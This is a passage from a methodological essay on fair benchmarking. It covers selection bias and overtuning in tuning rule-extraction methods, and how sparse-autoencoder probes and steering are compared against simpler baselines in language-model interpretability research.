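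Two corrections are even simpler. Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, splits the validation samples in half, finds the best configuration on each half and measures how much its error rises on the other half. Dividing the average rise by √2 estimates the bias for the full set, because the bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In simulations with 100 samples and nothing to learn, the lowest validation error averaged 45.6%, and the correction raised it to 49.4%. When there was something to learn, the correction overshot slightly, raising 7.1% to 9.9% against a true error of 9.0%. An older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani compares the best configuration within each fold with the best one overall. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against it because, with very small folds, it could turn an error rate of 70% into 140%.

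### The cost on MB-ER

With five outer folds, each round has 396 test samples and 1,584 development samples. Four inner folds divide the development samples into 1,188 for extraction and 396 for validation. Nested cross-validation of 14 configurations takes 5 × (4 × 14 + 1) = 285 extractions per method. The table shows the number of extractions multiplied by the published mean times.

| Procedure | Extractions | PedC5.0 | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED* |
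|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test set | 15 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 39 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| BBC-CV | 70 | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Nested cross-validation | 285 | 1.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 12.2 hours | 26.0 hours |

All of this is practical on one laptop. Using five networks in each outer fold would increase the running time of nested cross-validation to about 24 hours for ECLAIRE and 61 hours for REM-D.

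These are only rough estimates, because extraction time varies with μ and the published times are for the winning values of μ. The time for REM-D is especially doubtful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a mean of 154.69 seconds with a standard deviation of 772.87, but five positive times with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 346 seconds, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

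Dropping poor configurations early can reduce computing time. After each fold, Tsamardinos and colleagues resample the predictions made so far and drop any configuration that does worse than the current leader in more than 99% of the resamples. With 500 samples, this typically made cross-validation two to five times as fast, and the chosen models were at most 1.4% worse on average. With 100 samples or fewer, the chosen models were up to 9% worse, so Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend collecting at least 50 predictions before dropping anything. On MB-ER, the first fold already provides 396 predictions.

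### Tuning on validation data can still go wrong

A separate test set keeps the published score unbiased, but it doesn't guarantee a good configuration. A search can pick a configuration that scored well on the validation data by chance and pass over a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and measure it as the share of the search's gains that is later lost. Suppose the first configuration has a true fidelity of 90%, a later one that leads on the validation data has 94%, and the final choice has 93%. The search has lost one of the four points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

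In 2010, Cawley and Talbot showed on synthetic data that validation scores can keep improving while test scores get worse, but their evidence from real data was more limited. To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the tuning runs of seven large studies. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which the search never improved the test score by more than 0.001. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1, meaning that the search ended with a configuration worse than the first. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended with a worse configuration, so overtuning could be more common than these percentages suggest.

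A closer analysis covered 14,400 searches, each with 500 random configurations. Compared with a single validation split, five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by 25%, and repeating it five times lowered them by 38%. Using 5,000 samples instead of 500 lowered them by 47%. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off. A grid of 14 neighbouring values of μ leaves much less room for overtuning than 500 random configurations do, although the risk remains on small datasets. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a solution.

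### Using unlabelled inputs

Unlike most tuning problems, tuning rule extraction for fidelity doesn't require true labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define the task for unlabelled samples, since the network supplies the classes that the rules should match. Gene measurements from tumours whose subtype nobody recorded could therefore serve as extra validation data for MB-ER.

This could make the choice of μ much more reliable. With 10,000 validation samples instead of 396, the standard error would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.2. The experimenter can also test fidelity on unlabelled inputs that weren't used for tuning, which leaves more labelled samples for training the network.

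The inputs must come from the population the rules are for. Measurements from another hospital may differ systematically, and random combinations of gene values may not resemble any real tumour. High fidelity on such inputs would be weak evidence of high fidelity on the intended patients. Accuracy and AUC still need true labels, so a benchmark that reports them can't rely on unlabelled data alone.

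### Comparing methods by paired differences

Subtracting scores within each network, as recommended earlier, also helps within each test fold. Here are invented fidelities, in per cent, for two methods over five folds:

| Fold | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 1.5 |
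| Mean | 93.0 | 91.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A leads B in every fold, and the paired differences have a standard error of 0.2 points. A reader who sees only the means and standard deviations of A and B would calculate a standard error of 1.1 points for the gap and conclude that A might not be better.

But the overlap between folds makes the standard error of 0.2 too small, as in Roth's experiments, and *Validating the validation* cites simulations that show the same problem. Multiplying by Roth's factor of 1.7 gives about 0.36 points, which puts A's lead at 4.2 standard errors. A conventional test with five differences requires 2.8, so the conclusion holds. The factor is only a rule of thumb, because no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validated score, as Schneider and colleagues note.

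If each fold has several networks, the experimenter should average the differences within each fold before estimating the uncertainty. Five networks tested on the same samples don't provide five independent results, so treating the 25 differences from five folds as independent would underestimate the uncertainty.

With a single test set, the experimenter can pair the methods sample by sample. Let b be the number of samples on which only A agrees with the network, c the number on which only B does, and n the number of test samples. The gap in fidelity is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

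√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose that A agrees with the network on 375 of 396 samples and B on 365, with b = 16 and c = 6. The gap is 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.8. These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of test samples, so they don't show whether the result would hold for another network.

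For BBC-CV, the experimenter can use the same random draws of rows for both methods. For each draw, they choose one configuration for A and one for B, then calculate the difference between the two configurations' scores on the rows that were not drawn.

### What a table of best configurations may claim

Reporting each method's best test score is acceptable in itself. It is the highest score anyone could have got on these test data by choosing among these configurations. If fidelity decided which result to publish, ECLAIRE's 94.7% on MB-ER supports the claim that none of its 14 values of μ did better in that benchmark, but not that a user who tunes ECLAIRE should expect that score.

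The upper limit is useful if the table labels it as one and shows it next to the score of the configuration chosen on validation data, the default score and the lowest score. The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores are test fidelities in per cent.

| Method | Lowest | Default | Chosen on validation data | Highest (upper limit) | Configurations finished | Rules in chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
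| X | 84.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 14 of 14 | 48 |
| Y | 91.2 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 14 of 14 | 35 |
| Z | 71.3 | did not finish | 90.4 | 94.5 | 6 of 14 | 410 |

A user would probably do better with X or Y than with Z, although a table with only the highest scores would put Z first. The configuration of Z chosen on the validation data scored 4.1 points below Z's highest score. The gap may mean that Z has a very good configuration that is hard to find, or that one configuration scored well on the test data by chance. More validation data would help to distinguish between these explanations. Y is the best choice for someone who doesn't want to tune, since even its worst configuration reaches 91.2%.

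The default column matters because tuning can make a method worse. Eggensperger and colleagues also recommend scoring both the default and the tuned configuration on test data. If the tuned configuration scores worse, readers can see that the search failed.

In nested cross-validation, the upper limit is the highest test score in each outer fold, averaged over the five folds. The best score from a single μ used in every fold could be too low a limit, because different folds can choose different values of μ and their average may exceed it. Reporting the whole range also requires extracting rules from the development data with every configuration, not only the chosen one. On MB-ER, this raises the number of extractions per method from 285 to 350, or about 5.9 hours for ECLAIRE. The experimenter must choose the configuration on validation data first and keep it regardless of the results in the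 other columns.

### When the dataset is small

Researchers with few samples may object, with some reason, that they can't spare any for testing. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that datasets large enough for a separate test set are rare in the life sciences. With 100 patients, the score on a single test set of 20 could change only in steps of five percentage points.

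Nested cross-validation and BBC-CV partly address this objection, because both test on every sample without setting any aside permanently. The correction also matters most for small datasets. Varma and Simon found errors of more than 20 points with 40 samples, while the bias in the simulations by Tsamardinos and colleagues became small with several hundred.

Splitting the data still leaves less of it for tuning. With 100 samples, five outer folds and four inner folds, each tuning run extracts rules from only 60 samples, and the best μ for 60 may not be the best for the 80 in the outer training set. Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Lévesque that tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Setting aside an additional set for choosing the final configuration led to worse models because it left less data for the search. BBC-CV needs no inner split, so it extracts rules from 80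 samples each time.

An experimenter can't rely on the two errors in the uncorrected score to cancel out. Selection makes the score too optimistic, and extracting from fewer samples makes it too pessimistic. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* gives an example in which the two would cancel if cross-validation left out somewhere between 40% and 80% of the data. But that point depends on the dataset, the modelling technique and the number of models tried, so the experimenter can't know it in advance.

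No procedure can make up for having few patients. With 100 test samples and a fidelity of 90%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. Repeating cross-validation with new folds reduces only the variation caused by how the data are split. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repetitions, which is easy for PedC5.0 but could take days for REM-D.

With only 30 or 40 samples, it may be better not to tune. The experimenter can fix one configuration per method in advance, using results from other datasets, and run ordinary five-fold cross-validation. This takes five extractions per method and has no selection bias, but a method whose fixed configuration is poor will score lower than it could with tuning.

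## Comparing interpretability methods for language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same choices as those who extract rules from small classifiers. Much of the recent debate concerns sparse autoencoders, which are meant to turn a model's internal activity into readable concepts. Several benchmarks since 2025 have tested whether sparse autoencoders outperform simpler tools, and the results depend heavily on how the experimenters tuned each method.

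### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, at every layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. To check whether a layer holds information about the topic of a headline, a researcher runs headlines labelled by topic through the model, records that layer's activations at the last token, and trains a logistic regression to predict the topic from them.

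Activations are hard to read because each number usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes

z = σ(x·W₁ + b₁)

x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

The entries of z are called latents, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active. The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active at once, so a low L0 means high sparsity. Ideally each latent stands for one concept. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and describes the concept. One latent for the model Gemma-2-9B has the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors".

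An SAE probe is a probe trained on a few latents instead of on the activations. A researcher can also steer the model by pushing its activations along a latent's direction while it writes, which should bring the concept into the text. The earlier choices carry over like this:

| Choice | Rule extraction | Probing with an SAE | Steering with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network under explanation | trained classifier | language model | language model |
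| Intermediate component | C5.0 or CART | SAE of a given width and sparsity | the SAE and the descriptions of its latents |
| Configuration | μ | layer, number of latents | layer, steering strength |
| Score | fidelity | AUC on true labels | rating of the text |

A probe's AUC is closer to accuracy than to fidelity, so the scores don't correspond exactly. A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

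### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

SAEs might help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that only has to pick a few meaningful concepts is less likely to go wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets. The tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to recognising ungrammatical sentences, and the main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

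The baselines are five kinds of probe that work directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. Each was allowed ten settings. The SAE probes all use logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. The three SAEs used have about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

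Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know what someone gains by adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary ones. For each dataset, they did the following:

1. Choose the baseline probe with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on test data.
2. Do the same with the baseline probes and the SAE probes together.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Three invented datasets show how this works. Each pair of numbers gives the validation AUC and then the test AUC.

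| Dataset | Best baseline | SAE probe | Chosen on validation data | Gain in test AUC | Gain if chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.90 | baseline | 0 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.84 | SAE | −0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.82 | SAE | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Mean | | | | +0.003 | +0.013 |

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the larger toolkit chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and its average test AUC across all 113 was slightly lower than without SAEs. The scores with and without SAEs were identical on the other 99 datasets, so the average loss on those 14 was about eight times the overall average loss. The larger toolkit can do worse because it chooses probes using noisy validation scores. One fifth of 1,024 examples leaves about 205 for validation, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.02 if the true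 AUC is 0.9.

SAEs gave no overall advantage under harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and 19 class proportions from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful average gain from using SAEs at any of them. In two other experiments, they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested probes on altered data, such as translated texts. Validation data would be a poor guide to the test data in these experiments, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both. Experiments on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, led to the same conclusion but didn't include the tests on altered data.

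With very few training examples, the toolkit usually chose an SAE probe, but this is weak evidence that SAE probes are better. Many probes tied with a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. This rule makes the toolkit choose SAE probes more often and, if they are worse on such small samples, also lowers its test score. Averaging the test scores of all tied probes would avoid both effects.

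### What happens when test data choose the SAE

Choosing by test AUC would have hidden these losses, because adding probes to the toolkit can never lower its highest test AUC. In the invented example, choosing this way would have made the mean gain four times as large.

The number of available SAEs makes this worse. Suppose one baseline and ten SAE probes are equally good and differ only by luck. The baseline would have the highest test AUC on an average of one dataset in 11, and SAEs would seem to win on the other ten. Reporting the best of ten SAEs has the same problem as reporting the best of several values of μ.

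Kantamneni and colleagues did use test data at one earlier point, when narrowing down the SAEs, and they acknowledge the leak in an appendix. They calculated each SAE's average test AUC over all the datasets. Width hardly mattered, but a higher L0 and more latents gave better probes, so they kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths and included probes with 128 latents. They later scored the toolkit on the same test data.

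This leak favours the SAEs, because the researchers picked them partly for doing well on the test data, so it can't explain why they failed to help. Choosing them on validation data would probably have given them the same score or a slightly lower one. The effect is probably small, since chance has little influence on an average over 113 datasets. The leak would have been a serious objection if the SAEs had won narrowly.

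The choice of layer may instead have favored the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, much as someone benchmarking rule extraction might pick the network that suits one method. SAEs could be relatively stronger at another layer. On Llama, however, the baselines did only slightly better at their best layer than at others, which suggests that they would lose little at a nearby layer. Using validation data to choose the layer separately for SAEs and baselines would settle the question.

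### Five kinds of baseline against one kind of SAE probe

The comparison includes a similar number of configurations for each method, with 50 for the baselines and 60 for the SAE probes. The five kinds of baseline probe have ten settings each. There is only one kind of SAE probe, but combining three SAEs with two numbers of latents gives six versions of it, each with ten settings.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues didn't train XGBoost or a neural network on the SAE latents, and either might have done better than logistic regression. A factorial design would run all five classifiers on both kinds of input. But logistic regression was most often the best baseline, and SAE probes also did worse on average than the logistic regression baseline alone. The extra kinds of baseline therefore didn't cause the negative result.

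Trying more SAE configurations wouldn't necessarily have improved the SAE results either. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each additional SAE probe adds another chance that a poor probe will score well on validation by luck and be chosen over a better baseline.

The quality of the baseline had a clearer effect. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and their baseline used each activation's highest value. Although this treated latents and activations alike, a single activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is a poor summary of a text.

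Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random selection of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of them, and SAE probes that used the whole text beat it on 19.6%. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most, and selected between last-token and whole-text probes for both the SAEs and the baselines. The share of datasets where SAE probes won fell to 8.7%. The paper describes the selection as 60 datasets, but none of these percentages is possible with 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the better baseline and the new selection rule together removed five wins.

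### Comparing SAEs with one another

When researchers design new kinds of SAE, the SAE becomes the method under test and the probe part of the measurement. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same layers of two language models. They trained each SAE on the same amount of data and scored them all on eight metrics.

Sparsity in SAEs corresponds to the number of rules in rule extraction. An SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs the activations better, so comparing one design at an L0 of 50 with another at 200 mostly measures the difference in sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several sparsities between 20 and 200 and comparing the curves. They also advise against combining the metrics into one score, because the weighting would be arbitrary.

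Their results show why testing at a single sparsity isn't enough. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and finer concepts in nested groups, came first on five of the eight metrics at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often lost this lead above 200. They also reconstructed the activations slightly worse than some other designs, so a benchmark based on reconstruction alone would have ranked them lower.

Kantamneni and colleagues handled sparsity less carefully when they compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. For each design, they kept the sparsity with the highest average test AUC, which favours designs with more sparsities to choose from. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant even with this selection.

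SAEBench can create the same problem for its users. Karvonen and colleagues offer it both for tuning SAE training and for measuring progress. A developer who uses the same labelled concepts for both reports a score that was selected for being the highest.

### How much of a difference is noise

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how far SAEBench's scores can be trusted. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench, so this is not an attack by a rival. The simplest test was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

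2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor 2.78 comes from the t distribution for five runs. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
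| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading clue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one class damages only the probe for that class. The smallest reliable difference in targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents is almost as large as the score itself.

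After its publication, SAEBench adopted the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. With one latent, the smallest reliable difference is about nine times smaller than with the original five datasets. With five latents, it falls only from 0.012 to 0.008. The newer version also tunes each probe's regularisation by cross-validation, so the number of datasets may not be the only cause of these improvements.

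These figures don't include the noise from retraining an SAE. To measure that noise, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants clearly better than chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two use the 113 probing datasets, and one comes from RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can use an SAE to change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related ones, such as the language people speak there.

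On nine other metrics, a different variant ranked first with each of the three seeds. If the winner were random, this would happen with a probability of 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%, so we would expect it on about ten of the 27 metrics that showed no clear signal. The published winners on those nine metrics are therefore about as consistent as random draws. A developer who trains each variant only once can easily mistake a lucky seed for a better design. The count of seven could change in a larger study, because this one used only three seeds and SAEs for a single language model.

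A metric can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and added a perfect SAE by hand. Spurious correlation removal with ten latents gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents, the scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation with ten latents had practically no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true features. Probing did much better, although it hardly separated good SAEs from very good ones.

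Chanin recommends avoiding the two metrics that failed. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which came first in SAEBench on five metrics, including those two. Their lead on the other three, which are probing, RAVEL and feature absorption (a test for concepts with unexplained gaps), doesn't depend on the failed metrics.

### Tuning the strength of steering

Steering adds a strength parameter that has a large effect on the output. Weak steering leaves the text unchanged, while strong steering makes it incoherent or irrelevant. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

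They tuned the strength separately for each method and concept. They split ten instructions into two halves and generated a response to each instruction at 14 strengths. They then chose the strength with the best overall score on one half and scored it on the other. This keeps the published scores free of selection bias, but five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so some of the chosen strengths must be poor. Prompting avoids this problem because it only asks the model to include the concept and has no strength to choose.

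The 14 strengths also don't cover the same range for every method. Each strength is a multiple of the highest activation recorded for the concept. For most methods, this maximum came from the benchmark's own texts, but for SAEs it came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents and their descriptions. So, as with μ, trying the same number of values for each method doesn't guarantee that the ranges are equally good.

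Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light retraining of the model) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

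Difference in means takes the average activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 learns a direction for detection and steering together. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the paper that tests it, so its lead over the other steering methods calls for the usual caution about results reported by a method's own designers.

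The last two rows of the table separate the effect of the SAE from that of its descriptions. The other trained methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, while the ordinary SAE relied on a language model's descriptions to pick latents. Using the labelled examples to pick the latent instead raised the detection AUC by 0.222, so most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from poorly chosen latents. It didn't improve steering at all, which suggests that a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it.

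In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that better selection of latents can help with steering too. They matched latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also filtered out latents with little direct effect on the model's output. On several forums, the steering scores were close to AxBench's LoRA result and well above its SAE results.

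Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that they improved on AxBench by tuning the steering strength for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues say that they chose a strength for every concept in AxBench, so this difference can't explain the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 15 instructions for choosing among them. But when they tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. How the latents are selected and labelled therefore probably matters most.

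It is less clear how much of the gap to LoRA the SAEs closed, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts and the SAEs were tested on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the AxBench concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. The selection kept only concepts that the SAE appears to represent well, so someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. Only prompting and SAEs were compared on the same tags, and prompting was still better overall.

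Jørgensen and Hansen did one part of their tuning well. They adjusted the selection procedure on seven forums and one layer, and held out four other forums and a second layer. Comparing their method with LoRA and difference in means on those four forums would be a good test of their claim.

### Are SAEs meant for prediction at all?

An SAE user could accept all these results and still object that the benchmarks don't test what SAEs are for. A probe can only look for a concept that someone has already labelled, whereas an SAE may reveal one that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues note this advantage themselves. Karvonen and colleagues add that tests based on labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents, and that their own metrics may miss what researchers learn by examining latents by hand.

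A low AUC doesn't prove an SAE useless for exploration, but discoveries can also be compared with baselines, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in two cases. In one, an SAE latent that separated human from AI-written texts in a dataset responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style. An ordinary logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

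The other case concerns CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent activated on clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the activations also found mislabelled sentences.

On the sentences with disputed labels, the SAE latent agreed with the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. Logistic regression had learned from the original labels, including the wrong ones, so it would tend to repeat their errors. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate by the same vote, so the latent must have done worse on the other 75%. If it was 12 points better on the disputed quarter, for example, it was about 4 points worse on the rest.

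Both comparisons favour the baselines, because the researchers found each problem with an SAE first and only then checked whether logistic regression could find it. Knowing about a problem in advance makes it much easier to find. In a fairer experiment, separate teams would search the same datasets, some with SAEs and some with ordinary probes, and the researchers would count the real problems each team found in a fixed time. They should also count false leads, since an SAE has thousands of latents to look through.

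A discovery also needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to make it. The latent for living rooms detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, so its description was too broad. Another latent was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites recent calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. For an SAE, that means writing down what a latent is supposed to represent and then checking it on new texts, with a probe for the same concept as a baseline.

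Reproducing the discovery with another SAE is harder. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A concept that appears in one SAE but not another may still be real, because an SAE may not capture every concept. But a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't tell whether a concept absent from it is also absent from the language model.
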